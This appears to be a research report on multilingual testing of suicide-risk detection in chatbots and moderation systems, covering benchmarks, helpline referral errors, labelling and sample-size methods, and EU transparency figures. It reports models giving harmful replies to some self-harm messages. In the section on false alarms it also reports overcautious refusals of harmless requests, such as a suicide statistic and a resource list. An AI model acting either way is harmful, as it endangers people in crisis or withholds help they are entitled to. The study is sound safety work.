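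Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested five models on single messages from 12 public data sets. When the source was a longer conversation, they joined the user's messages into one, so their results do not show how chatbots handle risk that builds up over several turns. The share of harmful replies ranged from 0.26% for GPT-5 nano to 2.79% for Grok 4 Fast.

Those averages make the models look safer than they were for people in crisis, because 60% of the messages did not show a crisis. 17.5% of Grok 4 Fast's replies to messages about self-harm were harmful. Models sometimes answered an indirect request with neutral facts even when they could label the same message as a crisis. DistressBench found the same gap between recognising a crisis and acting on it.

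The table shows how long the conversations in these tests are and how the published results are broken down. It also includes EMPATH, a smaller test in Mexican Spanish.

| Test | Length of a conversation | Main comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DistressBench | 1 to 5 user messages | Models, kinds of support, age groups; English only |
| Transluce | About 20 messages on average | Models, developers, apps and direct access |
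| VERA-MH | Up to 30 turns | Models, five aspects of safety |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | 1 message | Models, kinds of crisis |
| EMPATH | Several turns | Models, 19 aspects of the conversation; Mexican Spanish only |

None of these comparisons is between languages. DistressBench is explicitly limited to English. Belli and colleagues describe varying their simulated users' age, financial stress and willingness to disclose, among other traits, but not their language. The examples that Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues print are in English. A good score on any of these four tests is therefore little reassurance for a service whose users write in Arabic or Haitian Creole.

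### A test in Mexican Spanish

The exception is *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), which includes the scenario of the woman who gave away her cat. One language model plays a person seeking help, and another scores the whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 19 aspects. Psychologists helped define a good response. The scoring guide lists indirect Mexican expressions of crisis, including "ya no puedo más" ("I can't take any more") and "quiero desaparecer" ("I want to disappear"). To score well on crisis resources, a chatbot has to offer Mexican services, such as Línea de la Vida, instead of the American 988 lifeline.

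In June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored an average of 8.8, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 8.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 8.1. A stricter scoring method, based on whether the chatbot had done five specific things, lowered the overall average from 8.5 to 7.1 and put Claude first. The average for reassessing risk as the conversation developed fell from 8.7 to 5.3. The models apparently sounded attentive without always checking whether the person's situation had changed.

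Results also varied widely when Chacón Sartori repeated the same scenario five times. Claude's score for providing crisis resources ranged from 2 to 10. GPT-5.5 had scored 6 for recognising a crisis in the original test but averaged 9.4 over the repeats. One person writing in Spanish could therefore get a nearly complete referral while another who wrote much the same thing got almost no crisis resources.

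This variation makes it hard to compare languages. Claude's scores for crisis resources had a standard deviation of 3 points. If that is typical, a team would need about 72 conversations in each language to reduce the margin of error on the difference between two languages to one point. EMPATH has scenarios in American English, but its published results are all from Mexican Spanish, so they cannot show whether the models would have done better in English.

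The scores also need more human checking. In a separate set of conversations, two psychologists agreed on which of two chatbots had done better in only 47% of the 17 cases they could compare, so it is hard to say what the correct score would be. Chacón Sartori works for MindSurf, which has its own emotional-support system, though none of the three models is its product. The approach is still worth copying because it starts with what people in Mexico say and the help they can reach.

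### What the developers report

Chatbot companies are best placed to find out how well their models recognise risk and offer help in each language, since they have both the models and the conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card sensitive conversations* gives separate scores for different kinds of content. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, GPT-5's score for handling self-harm intent rose from 0.874 for the August 2025 version to 0.933 for the October version. This clear overall improvement could hide a much smaller one in a language with few examples in the set.

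More recent summaries are no more specific about language. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports safer responses in severe cases where the danger becomes apparent only from the wider context. Recognising suicide risk spread over many messages requires this ability, though the finding also covers other dangers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's mental health results as comparable to those of the previous Opus model. Google told Axios that Gemini "continues to improve", but gave no figures.

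In September 2026 OpenAI also released MentalHealthBench, an open test that it developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts (OpenAI, *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). The test covers everyday difficulties as well as emergencies. Because it is open, clinicians who speak other languages could adapt it, but they would need to write new conversations rather than translate the existing ones, for the same reasons that translated training data is unreliable.

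None of these headline results is broken down by language. The most useful addition would be a table of missed crises and incorrect referrals for each language, with the number of conversations each figure is based on.

### The wrong number for the right person

A chatbot can recognise a crisis and still fail to direct the user to the right help. Researchers at Wrocław Medical University tested 29 chatbots with increasingly serious messages based on the Columbia scale. None met their criteria for an adequate response, Science in Poland's *Mental health chatbots fail to respond adequately to suicide risk* reports. The most common error was giving an incorrect emergency number. When the user gave no location, many chatbots listed American numbers. Even when the user named a country, only slightly more than half gave the correct local number.

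This is mainly a failure to handle location. The report of the study does not mention which language the researchers used, and a chatbot could make the same mistake with an English speaker in India. Some products have probably improved since. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues noted that GPT-5 nano often gave helpline numbers by region. But a language model that produces phone numbers from memory can always give one that is outdated or for the wrong country. It is safer for the software to look up the number in a regularly checked directory and for the model to explain it in the user's language.

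Language is poor evidence of location. Someone who writes in Spanish may be in Mexico, Spain or Texas, and someone who writes in English could be almost anywhere. A phone's network or internet address is usually a better guide, but it will sometimes be wrong for travellers and people who use a VPN (a service that can make a device appear to be in another country). If the person says where they are, the chatbot should use that location.

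The system therefore has to make separate decisions about the language of the reply, the emergency number and the helpline.

| User | Language of the reply | Emergency number | Helpline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican worker in Texas, writing in Spanish | Spanish | US | A US line with Spanish-speaking staff |
| Polish worker in Germany, writing in Polish | Polish | Germany | A line that answers in Polish and is reachable from Germany |
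| American student in Mexico, writing in English | English | Mexico | A line that answers in English and is reachable from Mexico |
| Spanish speaker, location unknown | Spanish | Ask for the country | Ask for the country |

Science in Poland lists 116 123 as a Polish helpline for people in emotional distress. Several European countries use the same number for such services, so someone who dials it in Germany will reach a German-speaking line. A chatbot could therefore give the Polish worker a number that is correct in both countries but reaches someone they cannot talk to.

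If no local helpline offers support in the user's language, the chatbot should say so before the user calls. It could suggest a text or chat service, where translation is easier, or help them write down where they are and what they need in the local language. A helpline in their home country may comfort them if they can reach it from abroad, but it usually cannot send an ambulance. If the user is in immediate danger, the chatbot should give the local emergency number first, even if the operator may not speak their language.

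When a chatbot does not know the user's location, asking a short question such as "Which country are you in?" is better than giving an American number. The chatbot should explain that it is asking to find the right helpline, because a migrant without legal status may fear that answering will bring the police. It should also suggest that the user contact someone they trust nearby, which it can do without knowing the country. If the user refuses to answer, it can offer an international helpline directory and continue the conversation.

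The banner has to follow the same rules as the model's reply. If the classifier gets the user's location from the network while the model infers it from the language, the screen may show two different helpline numbers to someone too distressed to work out which is right.

### What a crisis-protocol law can require

Moen describes two US state laws passed in 2025, California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions, that now require chatbot operators to have a protocol for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. As passed, neither law's crisis provision specifies the languages in which the protocol must work. It is therefore unclear whether an operator complies if its chatbot converses in Spanish but its crisis detector works only in English.

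To close this gap, a state could require operators to publish the languages in which they have tested both detection and referral, along with the error rates. It would not have to require equal performance in every language, which no operator could demonstrate at present. If a chatbot accepts messages in an unlisted language, the operator could at least show a permanent link to local helplines in that language, so that help does not depend on the detector.

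## Testing a detector language by language

A service that wants to know how well its detector works in Telugu or Haitian Creole will probably have to run its own tests. General guidance on multilingual safety testing hardly mentions suicide, and guidance on AI and suicide concentrates on English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the fullest example of the general guidance, describes how government AI safety bodies jointly tested two language models in ten languages. The tests covered privacy, copyright, crime and attempts to override a model's instructions, but not self-harm. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a workshop of AI companies and clinicians, takes English as its starting point because most of the research is in English and most of the leading companies are American.

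Ready-made tests are scarce too. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, audited 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 data sets. Only about 25 pairs of data set and language dealt with safety, almost all in well-resourced languages. Four of 23 recent model releases included multilingual safety results.

A team first lists the languages and varieties its users write in, builds a test set for each, and has native speakers label it with clinical guidance. It then measures missed cases and false alarms separately, chooses a threshold, decides what to do where detection stays weak, and keeps checking the detector after launch.

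### Listing the languages and varieties

Testing can start with a random sample of a few thousand messages, for which multilingual staff record the language, script and region, and whether each message mixes languages. This is better than relying on a phone's language setting, which is a poor guide to what its owner types. Software can sort the remaining messages, but it will mislabel some of those that most need testing, such as Hindi written in Latin letters.

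A single entry for "English" or "Chinese" is too coarse. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had native speakers label random tweets for hate speech, including 20,000 from each of four countries where Twitter users mainly write English. The best model's average precision, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds, was 43% for India, 12% for the United States and 9% for Kenya. A single English score would have hidden these differences, although they don't necessarily mean that the models understood Indian English best, because hate speech was also most common in the Indian tweets, which raises average precision.

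A useful list of languages specifies the variety and script of each entry. In the exercise by Vij and colleagues, for example, the Canadian team chose to test Hong Kong Cantonese in traditional characters, and then had to correct machine translations that kept slipping into Mandarin.

A team that cannot test every language at once could start with a quick check of how well the model behind its detector translates each one. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 language models and found that translation quality was a good predictor of performance on other tasks. If the model translates Twi badly, the team can plan a fallback for Twi straight away. A language that the model translates well would still need a proper test, because good translation does not show that the model can recognise despair.

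### Translated and native test sets

A translated test set has the same messages in every language. If a detector flags 80 of 100 risky English messages but only 50 of their Telugu translations, differences in subject matter cannot explain the gap. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) points out that without matched items, a gap between languages may only reflect how each test was built.

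A translated test, like a translated keyword list, lacks local ways of expressing despair. In another country, some items also no longer test what they were written to test. One prompt in the joint exercise was about infringing the copyright of a T. S. Eliot poem, but the copyright had already expired in Canada, where the Cantonese testers set their evaluation.

A native test set contains messages that speakers of the language wrote themselves. It includes their idioms, spellings and worries, but its content differs from that of the English set. A lower score in Telugu could mean that the detector is worse in Telugu or that the Telugu messages are harder to classify.

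Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, measured how well translated tests can replace native ones. They ranked 29 language models on a translated English knowledge test and on native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Agreement between the rankings (1 would mean identical) was as high as 0.89 where the native test covered similar school subjects, which means the two tests put about 19 out of 20 pairs of models in the same order. It fell to 0.51, or about three out of four pairs, for facts about Sweden. The Swedish test was also the only one without multiple-choice answers, which may explain part of the drop. Plain statements of suicidal intent are probably more like the shared school subjects, and idioms more like the Swedish facts.

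A careful team uses both kinds of test because together they help to locate the problem. These recall figures are invented:

| English | Telugu, translated | Telugu, native | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | The detector handles Telugu but misses local expressions |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.52 | The detector is weak in Telugu generally |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.78 | The translations are bad |

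This reading works only if the native sets are about equally hard. The team can help keep difficulty similar by giving writers in every language the same plan, such as 60 explicit statements, 120 hints and 120 harmless messages that use similar words.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) offers a good model for pairing risky and harmless messages. Its test set has two safe and two unsafe requests for each of about 250 local scenarios in ten African languages, so a guardrail cannot score well just by recognising the topic. A suicide test could pair a message from a student who hints at not wanting to live after failing an exam with one from a student who is only venting. A language model wrote the AfriGuard requests in English, the team machine-translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations, so the content is local but the wording is translated. For suicide risk,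 it would be better to have native speakers write the messages.

Translated test sets also need checking. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) used automatic quality scores, native speakers' ratings of 50 items per language, and a second round of judging after translation back into English. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues judged about one in ten translations to be wrong, even though the questions were simple ones about capitals and countries. Most of the errors were in the spelling of names.

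*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) reports large differences in F1 between languages on a translated test. The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 97 out of 100 when the conversations and safety rules were in English, and 78 when both were in African languages. The larger version fell from 95 to 52. The researchers discarded translations with low quality scores, but errors in the rest may still account for some of the drop. They excluded Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and its neighbours, because almost all its translations were unusable. A service with Tumbuka-speaking users would need a test set originally written in Tumbuka.

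The team should keep part of the test private, whichever kind it builds. Uppadhyay and colleagues found signs that several older public tests were in models' training data. They also cite evidence that training on an English test can inflate a model's scores on translations of that test.

### Labelling with native speakers and clinicians

Native speakers should label the messages, using definitions written by clinicians. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) matches each level of risk it defines to a response. The lowest level covers posts that mention suicide without personal risk, such as a message of support, and requires only that resources be available. Passive suicidal ideation calls for a conversation and follow-up. Active ideation with signs of behaviour calls for a prompt evaluation, and an attempt or immediate danger calls for emergency care.

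A psychiatrist wrote these definitions before labelling 516 English Reddit posts. Two colleagues then labelled 20 of the posts from the written definitions alone. Any two of the three disagreed on two or three posts, and never by more than one level. Twenty posts are too few to show that the other labels are reliable, but a team could repeat this check in each language with little effort.

Clinicians who know both the language and the region are hard to find. If none is available, a native speaker can explain what a phrase usually means and who says it, and a clinician can decide whether that meaning counts as risk.

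For *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues used three annotators per language or country. The annotators practised on batches of 100 posts until their agreement reached 0.7, on a scale similar to kappa, and a majority vote then decided each label. With suicide risk, discussing disagreements is safer than outvoting someone, because the dissenting annotator may be the only one who knows a regional phrase.

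Vij and colleagues recommend clear rules for borderline cases and extra labels for replies that make no sense. Their annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw an item again, so it helps to repeat a few items without telling the annotators.

A service could use a language model to suggest labels, provided that people check enough of them in every language. In the joint exercise, the model that judged replies disagreed with human annotators on more than 5% of items in six of the ten languages, including 19% in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. It often accepted replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information.

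Errors in automatic rules can look like real differences between languages. *HerHealthEval* (2026), a test about women's health, reports that a rule based on English keywords had been applied to French and Arabic text. The rule labelled far too many French and Arabic cases "routine" because the English words were missing. The fix was to label each English original once and copy that label to its translations. A suicide test also needs a native speaker to confirm each copied label.

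### How many messages to label

The number depends mostly on how precisely the team wants to know recall. The usual formula is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here *n* is the number of truly risky messages, *p* the expected recall and *d* the acceptable error on either side. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a recall of 0.80 to within 5 percentage points:

n = 3.84 × 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 246

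Only the risky messages count towards *n*, so the team divides *n* by the prevalence to find how many messages to draw at random. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* uses the same calculation for medical tests. If the team needs 246 risky messages and the prevalence is 2%, it draws 246 ÷ 0.02 = 12,300 messages.

| Prevalence | Recall to within 5 points (246 risky messages) | Recall to within 10 points (62 risky messages) |
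|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12,300 | 3,100 |
| 1%, about the share of imminent risk in the Hebrew crisis chats | 24,600 | 6,200 |
| 0.05%, OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT | 492,000 | 124,000 |

These figures are approximate. A table in *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* gives 264 positive cases instead of 246 for the same precision. At 60 messages an hour, one person would need 205 hours to label 12,300 messages, and three annotators who each label every message would need 615 hours in total. If the team measures recall to within 5 points in each of two languages, the difference in recall between the languages is uncertain by about 7 points.

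Published tests are often far smaller. The Arabic helpline study had only 18 high-risk test calls, so the 95% intervals for recall are wide and overlap a good deal, at about 67% to 97% for the English model and 44% to 84% for the Arabic one. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) used as few as 25 items of one type per language and combined the languages to get a clear result, which makes it hard to tell which language has the problem.

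Bujang (2023), in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, advises against recruiting very large samples just to show that a test is mediocre. By the same reasoning, a detector team can start with about 62 risky messages. If recall is near 0.45, the detector needs work, and the team can postpone measuring recall more precisely.

### Why keyword samples flatter a detector

Searching for messages that contain known phrases and labeling only those takes much less work. But like training data collected by keyword, the sample leaves out the unfamiliar idioms that the test should find. Suppose 600 of 1,000 risky messages contain a phrase on the list, and the detector finds 90% of those but only 30% of the other 400. Its true recall is 66%, but a test built from the list would put it at 90%.

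Research on hate speech gives some idea of how much sampling affects a detector's scores. Tonneau and colleagues reported an average precision of 9.4% on random tweets, 40% on academic data sets and 87.2% on short sentences written to test particular skills. Part of the drop is due simply to how rare hateful posts are. *NaijaHate* (2024) found that 0.16% of real Nigerian tweets were hateful, compared with 31% of the texts in English research data. Keyword searches also bring in many false matches. Of the three data sets compared in *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), the one that relied most on keywords had the smallest share of real abuse among its offensive posts.

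There is a cheaper method that can still find unknown phrases. The team sorts messages by the detector's score, reads a larger share of the high scores, and then scales up what it finds. In this invented example, the detector flags only the top band of 100,000 messages:

| Detector's score | Messages | Read | Risky among those read | Estimated risky in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (flagged) | 2,000 | 500 | 150 | 600 |
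| Middle | 8,000 | 2,000 | 75 | 300 |
| Low | 90,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 90 |

Estimated recall is 600 ÷ 990, or 61%, with a margin of about 8 points. A simple random sample of the same 5,500 messages would have a margin of about 13 points. The estimate is most sensitive to errors in the low band, where each risky message found represents 30. If the readers had found eight there instead of three, estimated recall would be 53%. Those few messages are also the most useful, because they are the risky messages the detector handled worst.

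### Choosing a threshold

Recall and false alarms should be reported separately because a combined score can hide poor performance on either. Ma and colleagues trained eleven models on the Lebanese helpline calls. On the Arabic transcripts, most had a macro-F1 between 65 and 90, but recall ranged from 28% to 100%.

False alarms are easier to measure because harmless messages are plentiful. In a random sample of 12,300 messages, a measured false alarm rate of 2% would be accurate to within about a quarter of a percentage point. The team should report the rate separately for harmless messages that resemble risky ones, such as jokes, song lyrics and offers of support.

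The effect of the threshold on staff is easy to calculate. Take the invented language B from the start, with 100,000 messages a day, 1% of them risky:

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 2% | 5% |
| Risky messages found | 450 | 750 |
| False alarms | 1,980 | 4,950 |
| All flags | 2,430 | 5,700 |
| Review time at 60 flags an hour | about 41 hours | 95 hours |

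With the lower threshold, the detector finds 300 more risky messages, and reviewers spend about 55 more hours reading, or 11 minutes for each additional risky message. That is worthwhile if the service can hire enough reviewers who read language B. It would need about twelve people on eight-hour shifts instead of five or six. If it can't hire them, most of the extra flags will go unread, unless the lower threshold only triggers a helpline banner.

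The number of reviewers needed varies by language. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, a 2026 audit of Twitter, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues found no score threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any of eight languages. The models still ranked tweets well, with about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores, so reviewers could start there. About 1,000 reviewers could prevent most exposure to hate in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many because of both the number of tweets and the quality of detection.

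A higher score does not necessarily mean greater danger, which matters if a service shows a banner at a low score and alerts a person at a high one. OpenAI's moderation tool separated the two lower severity levels defined by Krishnan and colleagues from the two higher ones well, with an F1 of 0.86. But its average F1 across all four levels was only 0.40, because it put too many posts in the most severe level. If a flag can lead to a police visit, a trained person should judge how urgent the case is.

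The team should choose the threshold on one part of the labelled data and report results on another.

### What false alarms do to people

No one appears to have counted how many supportive posts platforms remove by mistake, or how many needless police visits follow a flag, in any language. The Florida school figures include 72 hospitalisations but don't show how many were unnecessary.

A detector could plausibly lead to the wrongful removal of support posts, since classifiers make a similar mistake with hate speech. In both of their studies, Tonneau and colleagues found that models mistook tweets quoting or mentioning hate for hateful ones. Posts that beg a friend to stay alive or describe someone's recovery share much of their vocabulary with posts by people at risk, so every test set should include many of these support and recovery posts.

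There is more evidence about police visits and trust, though it comes mostly from interviews. People with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that forced emergency intervention can be fraught, especially for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. Some avoid helplines because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. An unexpected visit could be even worse for a migrant who also fears deportation, so false alarms may do the most harm in the languages where detectors are weakest.

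A correct flag can also lead to an excessive response. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate by Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, that three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. The others may well need help, but they usually don't need the police.

Oversensitive chatbots can also withhold harmless information. In one study the primer describes, Gemini did not give the annual number of suicides in the US, and ChatGPT did not list online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. A person who gets such a refusal may not ask again.

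### Fallbacks where detection stays weak

The simplest fallback is to show help, such as a small permanent link to a helpline, to everyone who writes in the language. This requires no detector and doesn't single anyone out as at risk. But people stop noticing things that are always on the screen, and a link doesn't help someone who can't bring themselves to call. It is also useless if the helpline doesn't answer in that language.

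Trained reviewers who speak the language can understand messages that the software misses. If users write only 500 messages a day in that language, one person could read them all in a single shift. For more widely used languages, this quickly becomes unaffordable, and few people will want a stranger to read all their private messages. The work is also distressing, and one reviewer cannot cover all hours of the day. Reading only the messages users report, plus a random sample, would be less intrusive but would miss more people at risk.

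If worrying posts are easy to report, friends can do some of the detecting, and they know the slang. The reporting form has to be in the user's language, and someone who reads that language has to respond to the reports. Reporting works better for public posts than for conversations with a chatbot, which friends don't see. It also does little for isolated people, and some users will report others out of malice.

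A company can also state that its detection does not cover a language. A school that knows its software doesn't cover Haitian Creole can rely more on counsellors and less on alerts. But people who encourage self-harm could use the notice to find languages that aren't monitored, and the company could treat it as permission to stop improving detection. Including a date for the next test would make the company less likely to stop. Schools and local helplines need the details most, so the company could give them the error rates and show ordinary users a short notice with a helpline link.

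These measures work better together. For a language the detector covers poorly, a service might combine the permanent link with easy reporting and a part-time reviewer, and leave out automatic police referrals until it improves.

### Signs of a gap after launch

The most obvious sign that a detector works poorly in a language is a flag rate near zero. Other signs are flagged texts that nearly all contain English words, scores that cluster just below the threshold, and a sudden drop in the flag rate after a software update. Reviewers may also reject far more flags in that language than in another.

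User reports are another check. Suppose friends report 40 posts in English and 40 in Turkish, and reviewers confirm that all of them are risky. If the detector had already flagged 30 of the English posts but only 4 of the Turkish ones, it probably detects risk less well in Turkish. Friends tend to report the clearer cases, so true recall may be lower in both languages.

A low flag rate can have innocent explanations:

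- There may be too few messages. If the usual flag rate is 2.8%, a language with 100 messages will have no flags about one time in eighteen. With 1,000 messages, zero flags would be almost impossible by chance.
- Risk may really be less common. In *HateDay*, 1.0% of German tweets were hateful but only 0.3% of Indonesian ones, and suicidal messages could vary in a similar way.
- People may use the service differently. If most of the Polish messages come from shops answering customers, few of them will show risk.
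- Bilingual users may switch to another language when they talk about their feelings.
- The language identifier may have filed the missing messages under another language.
- The detector may simply raise fewer false alarms.

The best way to choose between these explanations is to read a random sample of unflagged messages. In the invented example, 3,000 unflagged messages would contain about 17 risky ones in language B and about 5 in language A. If reviewers find hardly any, the low flag rate probably doesn't mean the detector is missing risky messages. If they find 17, they can add those missed messages to the training data while keeping the private test set separate.

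The team should rerun that private test after every update to the detector, and run it several times if the detector is a language model whose answers vary. It should also add newly written messages at least once a year, because a test set from 2026 will gradually stop resembling how people write.

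## What platforms publish about languages and how to read it

Outsiders can only run experiments with fake accounts and study the figures that platforms publish. They cannot run a test set through Facebook's detector or read a sample of the posts it did not flag. The most detailed figures by language come from the European Union, where the law requires the largest platforms to publish them, but few of these figures are about self-harm.

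### What the EU requires

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report on their content moderation every six months. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) quotes the part of Article 42 about staff. Platforms must give the number of moderators, "broken down by each applicable official language of the Member States" (the EU has 24), and describe their linguistic expertise and training. The same article requires an indicator of how accurate the automated systems are in each language.

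At first, each company used its own format and categories for its transparency reports. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, common templates took effect on 1 July 2025. The first reports to use them came out in February 2026 and the second in August 2026. Platforms may now count moderators under a language only if they have reached level B2, the fourth of six levels on the European scale. Someone at that level can follow a news article but could easily miss a teenager's hint about suicide or self-harm.

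### Moderators and automated errors in five languages

*Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a Danish government study by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, compared the February reports of eight social networks. The table uses the study's moderator counts, which are for July to December 2025. The last column shows the share of Facebook's automated decisions about posts that Meta later reversed. It comes from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the previous six months.

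| Language | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok | YouTube | Snapchat | Facebook's automated decisions later reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 659 | 366 | 316 | 89 | 18.5% |
| Polish | 126 | 50 | 291 | 49 | 9.7% |
| Danish | 25 | 11 | 24 | 56 | 16.2% |
| Latvian | 2 | 5 | 19 | 0 | 10.2% |
| Maltese | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.7% |

None of the eight networks has moderators for all 24 languages, and LinkedIn, X and Pinterest have none for Danish. TikTok's Danish team shrank from 27 moderators to 11 between 2023 and 2025, although the centre estimates that children aged 8 to 17 account for 43% of the time people in Denmark spend on the app. Snapchat's Danish team grew from 15 moderators to 56.

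TikTok cut its total number of EU moderators from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to Drecksler (2026) in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*. Software made 94.1% of the removals in those six months without human review, so the quality of moderation in each language depends mostly on the classifier.

TikTok's best-known accuracy figure is an average for the whole EU, so it does not show how accuracy varies between languages. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, the company confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 as accurate. Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok gave a figure of 99.1% in 2024, but that figure covered only videos and advertisements, so the drop does not necessarily mean that TikTok's software got worse.

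### How many users per moderator

One way to compare languages is to divide users by reviewers. In the first half of 2025, Facebook had 32.9 million users in Germany and 635 German-speaking reviewers, or about 52,000 users per reviewer. Latvia had 1.1 million users and three Latvian-speaking reviewers, or about 367,000 users per reviewer, which is about seven times the German figure.

However, countries and languages do not match. German-language reviewers also handle posts from Austria's 4.2 million users, which raises the number of users per German-language reviewer to about 58,000. Many people in Latvia write in Russian, which is not an official EU language, so the reviewers who read it do not appear in the table. If a third of users in Latvia wrote only in Russian, each Latvian-language reviewer would have about 244,000 users, roughly four times as many as a German-language reviewer instead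 of seven times.

Spanish shows the same problem on a larger scale. Facebook had 3,045 Spanish-speaking reviewers and 27.1 million users in Spain, or only about 8,900 users per reviewer. Meta says its Spanish and Portuguese teams provide global coverage, but it also says in a note under its table that other reviewers handle reports from outside the EU. It is therefore unclear how much time the 3,045 reviewers spend on posts from Spain.

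The same reviewers also work on Instagram, so dividing Facebook's users by the number of reviewers makes the staffing look better than it is. One resignation from a very small team can also change the ratio dramatically. Meta's next report listed two Latvian reviewers instead of three, which would mean about 550,000 users each if the number of users stayed the same.

The moderators counted may also be contractors or part-time workers, because platforms outsource much of the work and the templates set no minimum number of hours. Someone who reviews a few Danish posts a month can count as a Danish moderator. Platforms may also count one person under several languages. Snapchat's figures for individual languages add up to 1,939, but it has only 1,430 moderators in total. X lists 1,088 English-speaking moderators but a total of only 1,059 moderators, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

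Reviewers do not need to know the language of every post. Meta has about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for material it considers independent of language, such as nudity. They might judge a photograph of an injury as well as a Latvian speaker could, but they could not tell from a Latvian caption whether the person was asking for help, describing their recovery or encouraging others.

These counts are easiest to interpret when they are zero. If a network has no Maltese-speaking moderators, nobody on its listed staff can check whether its software interprets a Maltese idiom correctly. Differences between larger counts are much weaker evidence, and a service with many moderators in a language may still assign none of them to suicide and self-harm.

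### What a reversal rate measures

The last column of the table shows what Meta calls the automation overturn rate, the percentage of content acted on by automated means that the company later restores. The rate is lower for Latvian than for German, but that does not necessarily mean Facebook's software works better in Latvian. Meta warns that not every restored post was a mistake and that it does not restore every mistake.

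The overturn rate depends heavily on how often people complain. Suppose the software removes 1,000 posts in each of two languages, 200 of them wrongly. In the first language, 150 of the affected users complain and get their posts back, so the overturn rate is 15%. In the second, only 50 do, perhaps because the complaint form is badly translated, so the rate is 5%. The software looks more accurate in the second language even though it made the same number of wrong removals in both.

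Having few reviewers in a language could have a similar effect if those reviewers rarely have time to check complaints. A high rate may therefore partly reflect a platform correcting its mistakes. Maltese has the highest rate, at 24.7%, but Facebook has fewer than a million users in Malta, so the rate may be based on a small number of posts.

Meta's headline overturn rate for Facebook and Instagram together was 4.1%, lower than Facebook's rate for any of the 24 languages. The most likely reason is that it includes accounts as well as posts. Facebook's software closed 105 million accounts in the EU in those six months, and users got fewer than a million accounts back by complaining. The rates for individual languages are therefore a better guide than the headline rate to how the software handles written posts.

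The error rate for removals covers only posts that the software flagged. A detector that flagged one clear Latvian post a month and missed every other post showing risk could have an overturn rate of zero. Outsiders cannot estimate recall because the EU does not ask platforms to sample unflagged posts in each language.

The EU also keeps a public database of individual moderation decisions. *Trading nuance for scale?*, an analysis of 439 million decisions from eight large platforms, found that the database lacked language-specific data, which researchers would need to count self-harm removals by language. The analysis also found that platforms enforced most decisions automatically and uniformly across Europe. Even under uniform rules, the same software may recognise a rule-breaking post in French and miss its equivalent in Slovenian.

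Most of the world's languages are missing from all of these figures. TikTok said in 2024 that it moderated content in more than 70 languages, including Arabic and Turkish within the EU, and Meta's reviewers work in more than 80. Article 42 requires accuracy figures only for the official EU languages, so the figures don't show how well the software works in Arabic, even for users in the EU.

### What the reports contain about self-harm

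The common templates include a self-harm category, so readers can compare how many decisions each network makes on its own initiative. This table uses the Danish centre's monthly averages for the EU in the second half of 2025. The rates per million users come from dividing those averages by each network's own user count.

| Network | Self-harm decisions per month | Per million users | Decisions of all kinds filed under "other" |
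|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | 1,917,159 | about 22,700 | 0.2% |
| TikTok | 77,729 | 436 | 29% |
| Facebook | 37,046 | 141 | 70% |
| YouTube | 30,773 | 64 | 5% |
| Instagram | 17,966 | 62 | 49% |
| Snapchat | 968 | 10 | 91% |

Pinterest made about 160 times as many self-harm decisions per user as Facebook, but it is unlikely to have 160 times as much self-harm content per user. Pinterest users save copies of one another's pictures, so one removed image may count thousands of times. Pinterest may also apply the category more broadly. The centre notes that platforms do not explain whether a comment, for example, counts as a separate piece of content.

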